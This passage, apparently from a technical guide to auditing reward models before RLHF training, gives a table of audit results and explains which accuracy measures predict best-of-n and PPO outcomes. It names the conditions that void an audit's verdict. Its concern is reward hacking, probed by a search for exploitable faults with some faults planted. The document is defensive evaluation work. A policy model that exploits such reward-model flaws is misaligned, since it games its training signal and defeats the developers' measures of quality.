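| Search | 192 GPU-hours with access to scores only; no readable failures confirmed; the search found two of three planted faults |
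| Pilot | Three runs of 600 steps; independent judges preferred the trained policy on 61% of 800 new prompts; no fall in quality up to a drift of 20 |
| Not tested | Other languages, code, long conversations, and whether the labellers' preferences were right |
| Verdict | Suitable for this use under the listed perturbations, up to a drift of 20 |

The intended use matters because training and selection depend on a reward model's accuracy on different kinds of answer pairs. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers best predicted the results of selection with best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of very good and middling answers best predicted the results of training with PPO. On maths prompts, accuracy on maths pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results but only 0.15 with PPO results.

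The verdict should also specify which prompts were used, because accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of PPO results as Wen and colleagues paraphrased more of the test prompts. It is useful to specify the source of the answers too, although answers from the policy itself don't always make a better test. In the same experiments, accuracy on the policy's answers correlated slightly more strongly with PPO results than accuracy on RewardBench's original answers did (0.65 against 0.61), but less strongly with best-of-n results (0.64 against 0.75).

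The audit's verdict should no longer count after any change to the reward model's weights, input template or scoring code, or if its score is combined with another reward. The same applies if the team uses a new policy family, training algorithm or kind of prompt, weakens the drift penalty or trains for longer. A newly confirmed exploit also voids the verdict, even if nothing else has changed. If the full run exceeds a drift of 20, the team should pause training, label new answers from the current policy and audit the reward model on those before continuing.
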